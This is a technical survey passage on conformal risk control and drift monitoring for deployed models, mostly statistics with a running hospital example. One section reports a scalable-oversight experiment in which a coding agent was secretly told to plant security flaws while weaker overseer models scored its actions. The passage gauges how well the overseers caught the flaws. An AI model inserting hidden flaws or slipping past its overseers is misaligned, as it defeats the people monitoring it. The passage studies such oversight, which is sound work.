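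Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice part of the calibration. They assume that the operator has a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose risk is known to be within budget, and an improved but untested policy $\pi_t$. For a language model, an action is a whole response. They limit how much more often the deployed policy may take any action a than the safe one:

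$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

When β is very small, the result is the safe policy, and when β is large, it is the improved one. The sign ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

The operator starts with the smallest β and raises it as long as the estimated risk stays within budget. The estimate uses the weights described above and adds the worst possible loss on the new case, with the largest weight that case could have. The results for the two-action example, with the old version as the safe policy, are below.

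| Cap β | Share of detailed answers | Estimated failure rate | With the correction for the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 10% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 25% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 33% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 40% | 5.2% | 5.6% |

With a 5% budget, the hospital can set β at about 3. A third of its answers would then be detailed, compared with 10% before and 40% from the unmodified new version.

The hospital can produce such answers by *rejection sampling*, without rescaling any probabilities. It draws an answer from the new version and accepts it with probability $\beta\,\pi_0/\pi_t$, or always if that value exceeds 1. If it rejects the answer, it draws again. With β at 3, it accepts every brief answer and 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the detailed ones. Out of 100 draws it keeps 60 brief and 30 detailed answers, which gives the required shares. The hospital can change its budget by changing β, without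 retraining either model.

The theorem bounds the expected loss of the deployed policy by

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced by another. This holds for a finite sample, and the loss need not fall steadily as the policy becomes more cautious. But ε can be large when failures are rare. In the example, one more failure among the detailed answers would lower β from about 3.0 to 2.6, a relative change of about 17%. The definition of ε has to allow for the most influential case, so with a 5% budget and B equal to 1, the extra term could be about 16 points. The table shows only the estimate, so the proven limit for this small log would be far above 5%. Larger logs should make β more stable.

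The theorem also assumes exact permutation weights. In practice, Prinster and colleagues replace the sequence of past policies with a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. They do not prove that the guarantee still holds under this approximation.

### Medical answers and designed sequences

The medical experiment used GPT-3.5-Turbo responses that had already been divided into individual claims, each checked against reference answers. The task was to remove doubtful claims so that the share of false claims among the rest stayed below a target. As with the failure rate among released answers, a stricter threshold can raise this share, so ordinary conformal risk control does not apply. Prinster and colleagues used a related method, which picks the loosest threshold at which the average loss is acceptable and remains so at every stricter threshold. Over 25 random splits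 of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often far more.

This is good evidence for the rule about thresholds, but the experiment has no new policy, no likelihood ratios and no feedback. The design experiment tests all three. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, a stand-in for biological molecules, and a synthetic test function scored them. Some sequences were infeasible and counted as violations. After each round, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the results. The share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80% without control, but with control it followed the chosen budget while the designs continued to improve. Budgets above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

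A budget of 60% is far above the hospital's 5%, and an infeasible sequence in a simulation causes no harm. A third experiment, on choosing training data for regression models, used a 20% budget. The method kept violations at the target on three data sets and reduced prediction error, in some cases by more than unrestricted selection did.

### From an average to a high probability

The bound in Conformal Policy Control averages over the calibration data, so a hospital with unlucky calibration data may deploy a policy well over its budget. Guo and colleagues instead require that the deployed policy exceed the budget with probability at most δ.

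The method first replaces the impossible sum over orders with an approximation. It builds a table of the probability that each past policy gives to each recorded action, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. The last row supplies the weights. To estimate how far too low the risk estimates could be across all candidate policies, the method repeatedly multiplies each case's contribution to the error by random noise. The operator adds this margin to every estimate and, because the margin covers all candidates at once, may choose any that remain within budget. If none do, the operator uses the safe policy.

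If the right margin were known exactly, the guarantee would hold at any sample size. The noise method estimates the margin, and Guo and colleagues prove only that the guarantee holds in the limit as the number of rounds grows. The proof requires that the list of candidates be finite, that every action keep a probability above some positive minimum, and that the policies collecting the data eventually settle. A model that gets a substantial update every week may never settle, and free-text answers are so numerous that almost all have a probability close to zero. The guarantee also applies to each round separately, so with δ at 10%, it would allow about five over-budget policies in a year of weekly updates.

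In 500 simulated runs each of a breast cancer diagnosis task and a stock selection task, the method stayed within budget about as often as intended and had the lowest risk of the methods compared. The diagnosis task started with only 50 cases and added 20 per round. Both tasks included feedback from policy updates, but the tests with language models did not. For a set of safety questions, the researchers used a fixed series of fine-tuned versions that did not depend on the collected answers, and their medical test had no updates. The threshold rule of Prinster and colleagues kept more true claims on the medical data, but its share of false claims exceeded the target in too many splits, as expected from a guarantee about averages.

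### What a hospital would have to know

Correcting for a known change requires a more detailed log than most deployments keep. For every answer, the hospital needs the answer's probability under the version that gave it and under the version it wants to deploy. Computing permutation weights also requires the probability under every version in between. If a vendor runs the model and does not disclose these probabilities, the hospital can only estimate their ratios. If the model always gives its most likely answer, each answer has probability 1 or 0, so a log from the old version contains no information about how well the new version would do on questions it would answer differently.

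The old version must also have given the kinds of answers that the new one gives. If it had given detailed answers to one question in a thousand instead of one in ten, the log would hold about one of them, with a weight of 400. Long answers make such weights common, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new version makes each token of a 200-token answer 2% more likely, the ratio for the answer is about 52.

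The cap in Conformal Policy Control prevents extreme weights by preventing extreme changes. An answer that the safe policy would never give has a capped probability of zero, so the deployed policy never gives it either. This is the right response to an untested behaviour, but it also blocks some of the changes that an update is meant to make. If a guideline changed last month and the safe policy would never give the new dose, no value of β lets the hospital release an answer that does. Capping can also take a lot of compute. When an answer is a thousand times more likely under the new version than under the old one, a cap of 3 accepts only about three in every thousand draws of that answer.

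Finally, everything except the policy must stay the same. Suppose a new guideline raises the failure rate of brief answers from 2% to 6%. The new version, with 60% brief answers, would then fail on 7.6% of questions, but the estimate from the old log would still be 5.2%. The ratios also do not account for people's reactions. If doctors respond to detailed answers by asking harder questions, the mix of questions changes, and the probabilities of the model's answers cannot be used to calculate by how much.

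Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such shifts and, when they occur, either recalibrating or accepting weaker control of the risk. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the distribution of questions moves by a total variation distance of 0.02, the risk can rise by at most 2 percentage points. In the two-action example, an estimate of 5.2% would become a limit of 7.2%, before any allowance for sampling error. The hospital can calculate the effect of its own policy change exactly, but it has to assume a distance for the shift in questions because it cannot measure that distance in advance.

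## Guarantees on the long-run average that assume nothing about the data

An operator who can neither limit a shift in advance nor calculate its effect can still react to errors as they happen. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that results about limited departures from exchangeability do not help when a shift may be large, sudden and unknown. The operator can still get a weaker guarantee of coverage on average over the whole stream. This requires no assumption about the cases or the model, but the operator must learn the correct answer after every round.

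### Adjusting the error level after every round

The standard method is *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced. The operator keeps the target α fixed and varies a working level $\alpha_t$. The prediction set in round t contains every answer whose score is at or below the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past scores, so a lower working level gives a larger set. After each round,

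$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it did not, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and a step of 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

If the working level falls below 0, the set contains every answer and cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and cannot hit. Either way the next update moves it back, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates and rearranging gives

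$$\frac{\text{misses}}{T}-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T},$$

and the limits on the working level then give

$$\left|\frac{\text{misses}}{T}-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This bound follows from arithmetic alone. It holds for every sequence of hits and misses, including one chosen by an adversary, so there is no failure probability δ. The model may change at any time and in any way. The bound doesn't even require predictable updates, but if a hospital recomputed its sets after seeing the answers, the bound would limit the misses in its log rather than the misses its doctors experienced.

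With a starting level of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, the average miss rate may differ from the target by up to about 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 points after 10,000. Most of that range covers too few misses, which happens when the working level climbs towards 1. The average can exceed the target by much less, because excess misses lower the working level, which starts only 0.1 above zero.

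| Rounds | Bound on the gap in either direction | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 181 points (no limit at all) | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 18.1 points | 12.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 10.2% |

A larger step tightens these limits. With a step of 0.05, the miss rate after 1,000 rounds is at most 10.3%, but three misses in a row make the next set contain every possible answer.

The proof also depends on letting the working level go below zero. Clipping the level to a range such as 1% to 50% keeps the sets from becoming useless, but then no set is certain to hit, and a run of misses can continue indefinitely. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, withdrew their own long-run theorem because it was false for the clipped update they used in their experiments.

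On real data the method does better than its worst case. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of twelve stocks, refitting their model each time to the last 1,250 trading days. With a fixed level, coverage fell sharply for some stocks, including that of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over two-year windows varied about as much as it would for independent coin tosses with a 90% chance of success. But coverage varied much more when they used a score that did not divide the prediction error by the predicted volatility.

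### What an average leaves out

A rule can reach exactly 90% coverage without looking at any question by returning every possible answer in nine rounds out of ten and no answer in the tenth. In *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe this rule as a way of cheating. Its coverage is 10 points too high in nine rounds and 90 points too low in the tenth. These errors cancel, even though coverage is off by 18 points in an average round. Liang and colleagues describe the problem as measuring how far average coverage is from the target, instead of averaging how far coverage is from the target in each round.

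Adaptive conformal inference gets closer to this rule as its step grows. With a step of 1, a single miss at a working level of 0.1 would lead to at least eight rounds of sets that contain every answer.

Failures can also cluster. Suppose the first 1,000 cases are easy and every prediction set contains the true answer. The working level rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and the sets shrink. If a faulty update then makes every set miss, it takes 134 misses in a row to bring the level below zero. The miss rate over all 1,134 rounds is still within the bound, at 11.8%, because the early hits offset the later misses. No bound covers the chance of a miss in any one of those 134 rounds.

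Milder clustering occurs in practice. Opoku and Banahene measured the method's coverage separately for each hour of the day, using two forecasting methods on electricity data and two on weather data. Overall coverage was near the 90% target, but in three of the four cases hourly coverage missed it by an average of 5 to 7 percentage points, while chance alone would explain about one. An operator who watched only overall coverage would not notice that the sets were too small at some hours and too large at others.

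Khosravi and Huo reject long-run guarantees for their hospital because of such clusters, and adaptive conformal inference often exceeded the budget in their tests.

### Getting closer to a guarantee for each round

Bastani and colleagues keep the adversarial setting but require their method to reach the target separately over the rounds that use each threshold, and within each group of cases that the operator names in advance. The cheating rule fails this requirement because its coverage is zero in the rounds when it returns an empty set. For a group and threshold that occur together n times, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. An operator could address the pattern that Opoku and Banahene found by naming each hour of the day as a group. The guarantee is still a long-run average within each group, and rare groups take a long time to reach it.

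Any claim about a single round requires assumptions about the data. Gibbs and Candès bound the typical gap between actual and intended coverage for a fixed model, assuming that the state of a hidden Markov chain determines the distribution of each case and that the method has run long enough to settle. The bound depends on how fast the best working level moves. Even in the ideal case, a movement of 0.0001 per round allows a typical gap of about 16 percentage points.

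Another approach is to shrink the step over time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that the threshold never settles if the step is fixed, even when the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Sooner or later, a long run of misses occurs by chance and pushes the threshold to its maximum, and a long run of hits pushes it to its minimum. Coverage therefore keeps returning to values near 0% and near 100%.

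They adjust the score threshold directly, with a step $\eta_t$ that shrinks slightly faster than $1/\sqrt t$. For i.i.d. cases and scores with a continuous distribution, coverage in each round then converges to the target, even with a model trained during the run, provided the model itself converges. The long-run guarantee survives for arbitrary data, but it is weaker. If scores lie between 0 and B, the average is off by at most

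$$\frac{B+\eta_1}{\eta_T\,T}.$$

With B equal to 1, a fixed step of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.2 percentage points after 10,000 rounds, while the decaying step that Angelopoulos and colleagues use in their experiments, $t^{-0.6}$, gives 5. The decaying step is smaller by then, so it also reacts more slowly. If a change at that point requires the threshold to rise by 0.2, the fixed step takes five misses to raise it that far and the decaying step takes 56. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest enlarging the step again when a shift appears, and they prove that the long-run guarantee still holds if such resets are rare enough. A hospital that retrains its model every week may never reach the stable period when a small step helps.

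Their experiments also show that a recent hit rate close to the target can hide unstable coverage. On electricity demand in New South Wales and on a shuffled set of photographs, the fixed step produced wildly varying thresholds, and coverage on held-out data swung with them. Its hit rate over the latest 1,000 rounds still stayed closer to 90% than that of the decaying step, because it made up for each run of misses with sets that were far too wide.

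Liang and colleagues change the measure of success instead. In each round, they measure how far the probability of coverage, given everything observed so far, is from the target. The sum of these distances is the *training-conditional regret*. A set that is too large in one round cannot make up for a set that is too small in another, so the cheating rule's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

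Their algorithm keeps one threshold for each block of cases, re-estimates it at the end of the block, and makes each block three times as long as the last. If the number of misses within a block is too far from the expected number, the algorithm treats this as drift and restarts with short blocks. After T cases with N sudden changes, regret is at most about $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, and no method that sets thresholds from past scores can improve on this rate. Over 10,000 cases, this corresponds to an average gap of about 1 point with no changes and 5 points with 24 changes. If a change occurs every 200 cases, the average gap stays at about 7 points however long the system runs.

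This rate omits large constants. With the alarm set as the theorem specifies and a 90% target, the alarm could not go off in the first 17,000 cases even if every one were a miss. At 200 cases a week, that is more than a year and a half. Until then, only the re-estimation at the end of each block would correct the threshold. An operator could choose a more sensitive alarm, but the theorem as stated would not cover it.

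The theorem also assumes that the cases are independent, which rules out users who adapt to the model. The scores must come from a model trained on separate data. A second version of the algorithm allows training on the stream itself, but only if the learning method is stable, meaning that replacing one of m training cases changes any prediction by at most a constant divided by m. This version also requires the distribution of outcomes to be smooth.

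### From prediction sets to decisions

A hospital that releases free-text answers cannot return the set of all possible answers, but it can withhold an answer. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update to decisions. The operator has a setting λ, with higher values meaning bolder decisions, and adjusts it after each loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1:

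$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\ell_t).$$

The proof again adds up the updates, but it needs a substitute for the set that cannot miss. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the decisions are *eventually safe*: if λ stays at or below some value $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is within the target. A robot may need several rounds to get out of someone's way, so K can exceed 1. The average loss after t rounds is then at most

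$$\alpha+\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta+K}{t}.$$

Suppose the hospital uses λ as its release threshold and withholds everything when λ is 0 or less. If λ starts at 0.2, the step is 0.01 and the target is 5%, released failures make up at most 7.1% of the first 1,000 questions. But the contract limits failures as a share of released answers. The hospital cannot fix this by updating λ only when it releases an answer, because once λ reached 0 it would release nothing and λ would never rise again.

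Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a plaza among recorded pedestrians. The method adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, to keep the nearest person at least two metres away on average. The robot crossed in 16 to 20 seconds, compared with 25 to 27 seconds for a planner that steered around adaptive prediction sets, partly because the method ignored prediction errors about people who were not in the robot's way. At the smallest of four step sizes, the average distance to the nearest person was 3.3 metres, well above the target, but the robot still collided with somebody.

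### How cautious an overseen agent should be

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use conformal decision theory to control an AI agent that weaker models oversee. The agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe default. Each overseer scores every action, and an action's penalty is the total amount by which its scores differ from those of the default. The system picks the action with the highest value of

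$$\text{usefulness}-\lambda\times\text{penalty}.$$

Here a higher λ means more caution, so λ rises after a bad outcome and falls slightly after a good one. At a high enough λ the agent always takes the default, which makes the system eventually safe.

The quality of the overseers determines how many failures occur before λ is high enough. Suppose usefulness lies between 0 and 1, λ starts at 0 and the step is 0.3. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least 0.5, the theorem allows about 8 bad outcomes beyond the budget. If overseers barely notice the difference and the penalty may be as low as 0.05, the theorem allows about 68.

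In the main experiment, a coding agent worked on 300 software problems, and the researchers had secretly told it to include a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions. The share of accepted solutions that had a flaw was 5.0% for a target of 5%, 9.7% for a target of 10%, and 17.0% for a target of 20%. In text-based games with ethical choices, the violation rate was 10.9% for a target of 10%.

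These figures confirm the arithmetic, but they do not show that the overseers recognised the flaws, since the update would push the rate towards the target even with poor overseers. The share of problems solved is a better measure of the overseers' contribution. At the 5% target, the system solved 14.3% of the problems. It solved 12.0% when it always chose the default and 29.0% without oversight, but without oversight 55% of accepted solutions had a flaw. Choosing the unsupervised solution at random for one problem in eleven, and the default for the rest, would also give 5% flawed solutions and would solve about 13.5%. At this target, the overseers therefore added about two solved problems out of 300.

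The system also received feedback after every problem on whether the solution it had accepted contained a flaw, because the researchers had planted the flaws. An operator might not discover a real flaw for months. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of at most D rounds adds only D/(t + 1) to the bound after t + 1 rounds, but a flaw that nobody ever discovers counts as a success and makes the system accept solutions more readily.

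### When an average is the right promise

A guarantee on the long-run average suits operators whose losses are frequent, individually tolerable and quickly visible, and who care about the total. A factory robot that drops 5% of the items it picks up costs about the same whether the drops are spread out or come together. In simulations of such a robot, Lekeufack and colleagues kept the average share of failed grasps within a 5% target by adjusting the conveyor belt's speed, without knowing how speed affected failures. The guarantee also suits a forecaster whose misses all do similar harm, and it holds even if the market or the weather changes completely.

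A guarantee on the long-run average does not suit an operator who must answer for each period, such as the hospital under its contract, or one whose failures cannot be reversed. It also does not protect a patient who encounters the system only once, on a day when it performs badly. Overman and Bayati say that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and the update rule shows why. With a target of one disaster in 100,000 actions, the system becomes slightly bolder after every action that goes well, and more cautious only after the first disaster.

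A long-run average may still be useful to the same hospital. If the hospital sends doubtful answers to a pharmacist before release, and the pharmacist corrects every error, a long-run target for unnecessary referrals is reasonable, because a week with too many of them wastes staff time but doesn't harm patients.

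## Alarms on a model that learns from the errors being monitored

Methods that steer a long-run average adjust after every error, but they do not alert the hospital that something has changed. The hospital needs an alarm to do this, and the alarm could prompt it to retrain the model, withdraw it or look for a cause. Statisticians build an alarm around a hypothesis and limit the chance that it goes off while the hypothesis is true. They use three hypotheses, each suited to a different question.

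| Question | Hypothesis under test | An alarm is false if | A correct alarm can still be harmless if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the order of the cases matter? | The scores are exchangeable | The scores really are exchangeable | The model has improved, or the mix of patients has changed without affecting its errors |
| Has the risk passed a limit? | The average risk so far has never exceeded the validated risk by more than a tolerance | The average has always stayed within the limit | The bad stretch is already over |
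| Has the shift outrun the correction? | The right answers to given questions have not changed, and the estimated change in the mix of questions is accurate | Both parts hold | The estimate was poor but the predictions were fine |

The limit on false alarms applies only while the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false for a harmless reason, daily alarms would not violate the guarantee.

### Betting that the order matters

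The usual tool for the first question is the *conformal test martingale*, which *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses to decide when a model needs retraining. For each new case, the monitor computes a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are higher than the new one, with ties broken at random. A small p-value means the case fits the model unusually badly. If the cases are exchangeable and the score function never changes, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so earlier ones don't help predict the next.

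A gambler can bet on small p-values by multiplying wealth by 1.5 − p after each case. This factor averages 1 if p is uniform, so wealth is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, wealth then has at most a 1% chance of ever growing from 1 to 100. If a change pushes every p-value down to about 0.1, the factor becomes 1.4 and wealth passes 100 after 14 cases. Vovk and colleagues divide the wealth among bets on small p-values, bets on large ones and no bet, and move a little between them at every step.

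They tested the method by training models to predict the quality ratings of white wines and then switching to red ones. With a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and an alarm threshold of 100, the median alarm came after 70 red wines when the score was the signed error and after 222 when it was only the size of the error. The median fell to 29 when the score used no ratings, only the distance to the nearest training wine. However, that score would also react to unfamiliar wines whose ratings the model predicts well.

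In some runs wealth stopped growing partway through the red wines, because enough of them had accumulated among the past scores that the next one no longer looked unusual. Wealth also shrinks before any change occurs, and once it is down to 0.001 it must grow by a factor of 100,000 to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues therefore adapt two older rules. CUSUM measures by what factor wealth has risen from its lowest earlier point, and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the factors from every earlier point. Neither rule limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but with a threshold of 10,000 each runs for at least 10,000 exchangeable cases on average before raising one, or 50 weeks at a hospital with 200 questions a week.

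When a hospital updates its model weekly, scores from different versions may not be exchangeable. If retraining improves the model, the improvement itself sets off the alarm, because the new scores are lower, the p-values are large, and the gambler who bet on large p-values wins.

### Why the gambler must not see everything

The gambler must bet on p-values instead of on the outcomes themselves. For pass-or-fail outcomes, *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the gambler bets on the full history, any nonnegative supermartingale that is valid for every exchangeable sequence can never increase, so it never raises an alarm on any data.

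Their proof uses a general geometric property, but a shorter argument gives the reason. Suppose wealth is now 1 and would become a after a pass and b after a failure. Independent outcomes with a constant failure rate p are exchangeable, so the bet must satisfy

$$(1-p)\,a+p\,b\le 1\qquad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Taking p close to 0 forces a to be at most 1, and taking p close to 1 does the same for b, so neither outcome can increase wealth. The earlier bets against a failure rate of 5% or more could gain after each pass because their hypothesis excluded low rates.

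Conformal p-values avoid the problem by discarding information. Suppose the true failure rate is 50% and the first ten answers all happen to pass. If the next one fails, its p-value is below 1/11. Someone who knew the rate and the ten outcomes would put the chance of such a low p-value above 50%, while someone who had seen only the earlier p-values would put it at 1/11, whatever the failure rate. Wealth from bets that are fair given only the earlier p-values can change, so it can grow. But the hospital must not use its raw records to choose when to stop the test and report its wealth. If it did, the chance of ever reaching the threshold would still be limited, but the expected wealth at the chosen moment could exceed 1.

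The other way to avoid the theorem's restriction is to use an e-process that is not a supermartingale. Ramdas and colleagues run a separate betting game against each possible failure rate and use the lowest wealth across the games as the e-process. If the outcomes are exchangeable, one of the games is against the true rate. The lowest wealth cannot exceed the wealth in that game, so its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, including one based on the raw records.

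Their games involve betting that one outcome affects the chance of the next. On 4,404 days of rainfall records for north London, the evidence against exchangeability became overwhelming. It also exceeded $10^{20}$ on simulated outcomes that were independent of one another but whose rate jumped from 10% to 40% halfway through. No test can find every departure from exchangeability. If only the first answer had a different failure rate from the rest, for example, the record would contain almost no evidence of it.

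### Watching the risk itself

A hospital that cares only about harm can monitor the failure rate directly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe the standard method, which they credit to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022). It computes an upper bound on the risk at validation and a lower bound on the average risk since deployment. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance. If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The distribution may change in any way between rounds, but the model stays fixed.

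Suppose the hospital's model failed on 4% of 1,000 validation questions. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 8.3% on its failure rate, and adding a tolerance of one percentage point makes the limit 9.3%. If the model then runs at 4% for 5,000 answers before its failure rate jumps to 20%, the average since deployment takes about 2,500 more answers to pass the limit, or 12 weeks at 200 answers a week. The allowance for chance delays the alarm further, but this kind of monitor doesn't raise an alarm for harmless shifts.

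It also needs checked answers in every round. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number needed by having another model judge the unchecked answers and using a few true labels to correct its bias. For example, the judge might fail 5% of 180 unchecked answers. If it also fails 5% of 20 checked answers, but specialists fail 10% of those 20, the estimated failure rate is 5% + (10% − 5%), or 10%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, so the limit on false alarms needs no assumption about the judge's quality. Zhang and colleagues note that a 2025 method by Schirmer and others can work without true labels but needs assumptions about the judge's error rates.

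### Allowing for shifts the system can correct

Some shifts call for an adjustment rather than an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a monitor for such shifts. It starts as an ordinary conformal test martingale, run alongside a second one that uses only the inputs. When the second detects a change, WATCH estimates how the mix of inputs has shifted and uses that estimate to reweight the old scores, as in weighted conformal prediction. The main martingale then uses weighted p-values, which are uniform if the reweighting is correct.

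The paper's example is a model that predicts sepsis. If younger patients start to arrive and the training data include plenty of them, reweighting accounts for the change and the main alarm stays quiet. If the new patients are far older than any in the training data, reweighting old cases cannot represent them, so both monitors go off. If a new microbe makes sepsis worse in children, the patients' ages do not change and only the main alarm goes off. The hospital can therefore tell a change in its patients from a change in the disease.

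On three data sets with a mild shift in the inputs, coverage stayed at or above its 90% target, yet ordinary conformal test martingales raised alarms on all three, while WATCH raised none. When the relation between inputs and answers changed, WATCH took 121 to 183 cases on average to react, compared with 514 to 985 for a betting version of risk monitoring. WATCH was faster partly because it can react to any change in that relation, whereas a risk monitor reacts only once there is evidence that the error rate has risen.

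The guarantee assumes that the estimated shift is accurate, so a poor estimate may trigger an alarm. WATCH adjusts only the prediction sets, and the underlying model stays frozen. Prinster and colleagues leave monitoring generative models and AI agents to future work.

### One stream of errors for learning and for the alarm

When a model learns during use, the simplest design feeds its errors to both the learning rule and the alarm. In October 2026, Han, Li and colleagues tested this design in *The Premise Is the Problem*, using three pretrained forecasting models (TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5) and five public data streams: two of transformer oil temperatures and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. At every step, a model forecast the next 96 values.

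A small adapter corrected the output of fixed forecasting models by learning a multiplier and an offset for each of the 96 steps ahead. The score was the sum of the 96 squared errors, each divided by its expected size. A conformal test martingale ranked each score among the previous 250 and raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20. Each alarm reset the wealth to 1 and made the adapter learn faster for 50 steps.

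The alarm went off in all 135 runs on uncorrupted data, between 18 and 1,340 times per run. It has no proven limit on false alarms, because it discards old scores and restarts each time it goes off. Han and colleagues therefore also ran the textbook version, which keeps every score and never resets, on 180 recorded runs in which the alarm had no effect on the adapter. Wealth reached 20 in all 180 runs, but if the scores had been exchangeable, the expected number would have been at most nine. Wealth reached a million in all 90 runs where the adapter learned all its settings.

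These counts alone do not show that anything was wrong with the alarm, because the runs are 15 combinations of model and stream repeated with small variations, and real weather and traffic do change. Simulations in which nothing drifts give better evidence about the cause. The alarm went off in at most one run out of 60 when the researchers fed it independent random scores, but in all 60 when they connected the whole system to a simulated stream with constant parameters and independent noise.

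One cause of the alarms was the adapter's estimate of how noisy the data are. While the estimate was settling, the average score rose from 90.2 towards its correct value of 96, so most new scores were higher than most old ones. Eleven versions of the system that learned this estimate after the usual warm-up raised alarms in all 60 runs, while eight that held it fixed did so in one to three runs. Waiting 2,000 steps instead of 500 before starting the alarm also solved the problem. On the real data, however, all 45 runs still raised alarms when the estimate was held fixed.

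### Labels that overlap

The more general cause is that consecutive forecasts are scored against mostly the same true values. A forecast made at hour 0 covers hours 1 to 96, and the next one covers hours 2 to 97, so they share 95 of their 96 true values. Since 96 consecutive forecasts cover each hour, one surprising value raises all 96 of their scores.

If the squared errors are 1, 1, 1, 10, 1, 1, 1, the sums over successive three-step windows are 3, 12, 12, 12, 3. The gambler treats the three high sums as separate pieces of evidence, though they all come from the single error of 10. With the simple bet above, nine p-values of 0.1 in a row are enough to multiply the gambler's wealth by 20.

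Han and colleagues prove that such scores are not exchangeable, even if the forecasts are as good as possible, the noise is independent and the scorer is given the exact size of the noise. In an exchangeable sequence, every pair of scores would have the same joint distribution. Here, neighbouring scores share 95 values and have a correlation of 95/96, while scores 96 steps apart share no values and are independent.

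The proof does not establish how often the alarm will go off, so the researchers simulated 60 runs of 20,000 steps under each of two conditions. In one, every forecast got 96 fresh noise values, and in the other, all forecasts shared a single path of noise, as in reality. The table gives the results for the textbook test. Its last two columns use overlapping scores, but only as many as would remain if one kept every 96th score.

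| Scorer | Fresh labels | Overlapping labels | Every 96th score | Equally many consecutive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true values | 2 or 3 of 60 | 58 or 59 of 60 | 0.9% | 73.5% |
| Adapter that keeps learning | 1 or 2 of 60 | 54 or 55 of 60 | 0.3% | 71.9% |

The first row involves no learning, no drift and no mistake in the model, so overlap alone must account for the alarms. The alarms are technically correct because the scores are not exchangeable, but they never were, and nothing had changed that an operator could act on. The same would happen at a hospital that predicts every hour whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours, since consecutive outcome windows share 23 hours.

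On the real streams, overlap is an important cause of alarms but not the only one. Keeping every 96th score reduced the share of sequences that set off the textbook test to between 3% and 4%, compared with 63% to 67% for equally many consecutive scores. Weather remained well above the 5% reference. Scoring one step of the forecast at a time removes the direct overlap, but the test still reached its threshold in 31% of cases for forecasts two to eight steps ahead, and in 83% for 25 to 96 steps ahead. A cold front that a model fails to foresee can cause errors in many successive forecasts. The errors of the frozen models, which had no adapter, set off the test in all 45 runs, or in 39 when the scoring allowed for changes in the size of the errors. So on four of the five streams, the dependence was there before the adapter learned anything.

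### What the alarms set off

An unnecessary alarm mattered here because the response to it changed how the adapter learned. One part of the response, the reset, multiplied the adapter's uncertainty about its own corrections by four, which gave the newest errors more influence. The weather data contain a freak event lasting three steps. The table shows the mean squared error on that stream, with ranges over three random seeds. "Broke down" means that the running error passed 100 times that of a simple seasonal forecast, at which point the researchers stopped the run.

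| System | TiRex | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.140 | 0.159 | 0.125 |
| Adapter without an alarm | 2.032 | 3.575 | 0.361 |
| Adapter with alarm and full response | Broke down | Broke down | 2.571–3.061 |
| The same without the reset | 0.247–0.257 | 0.383–0.434 | 0.136–0.141 |

The reset alone also made the first two models break down, so it was the main cause of the damage at this event. Over 450 runs, most with deliberately corrupted feedback, removing the reset cut breakdowns from 60 to one.

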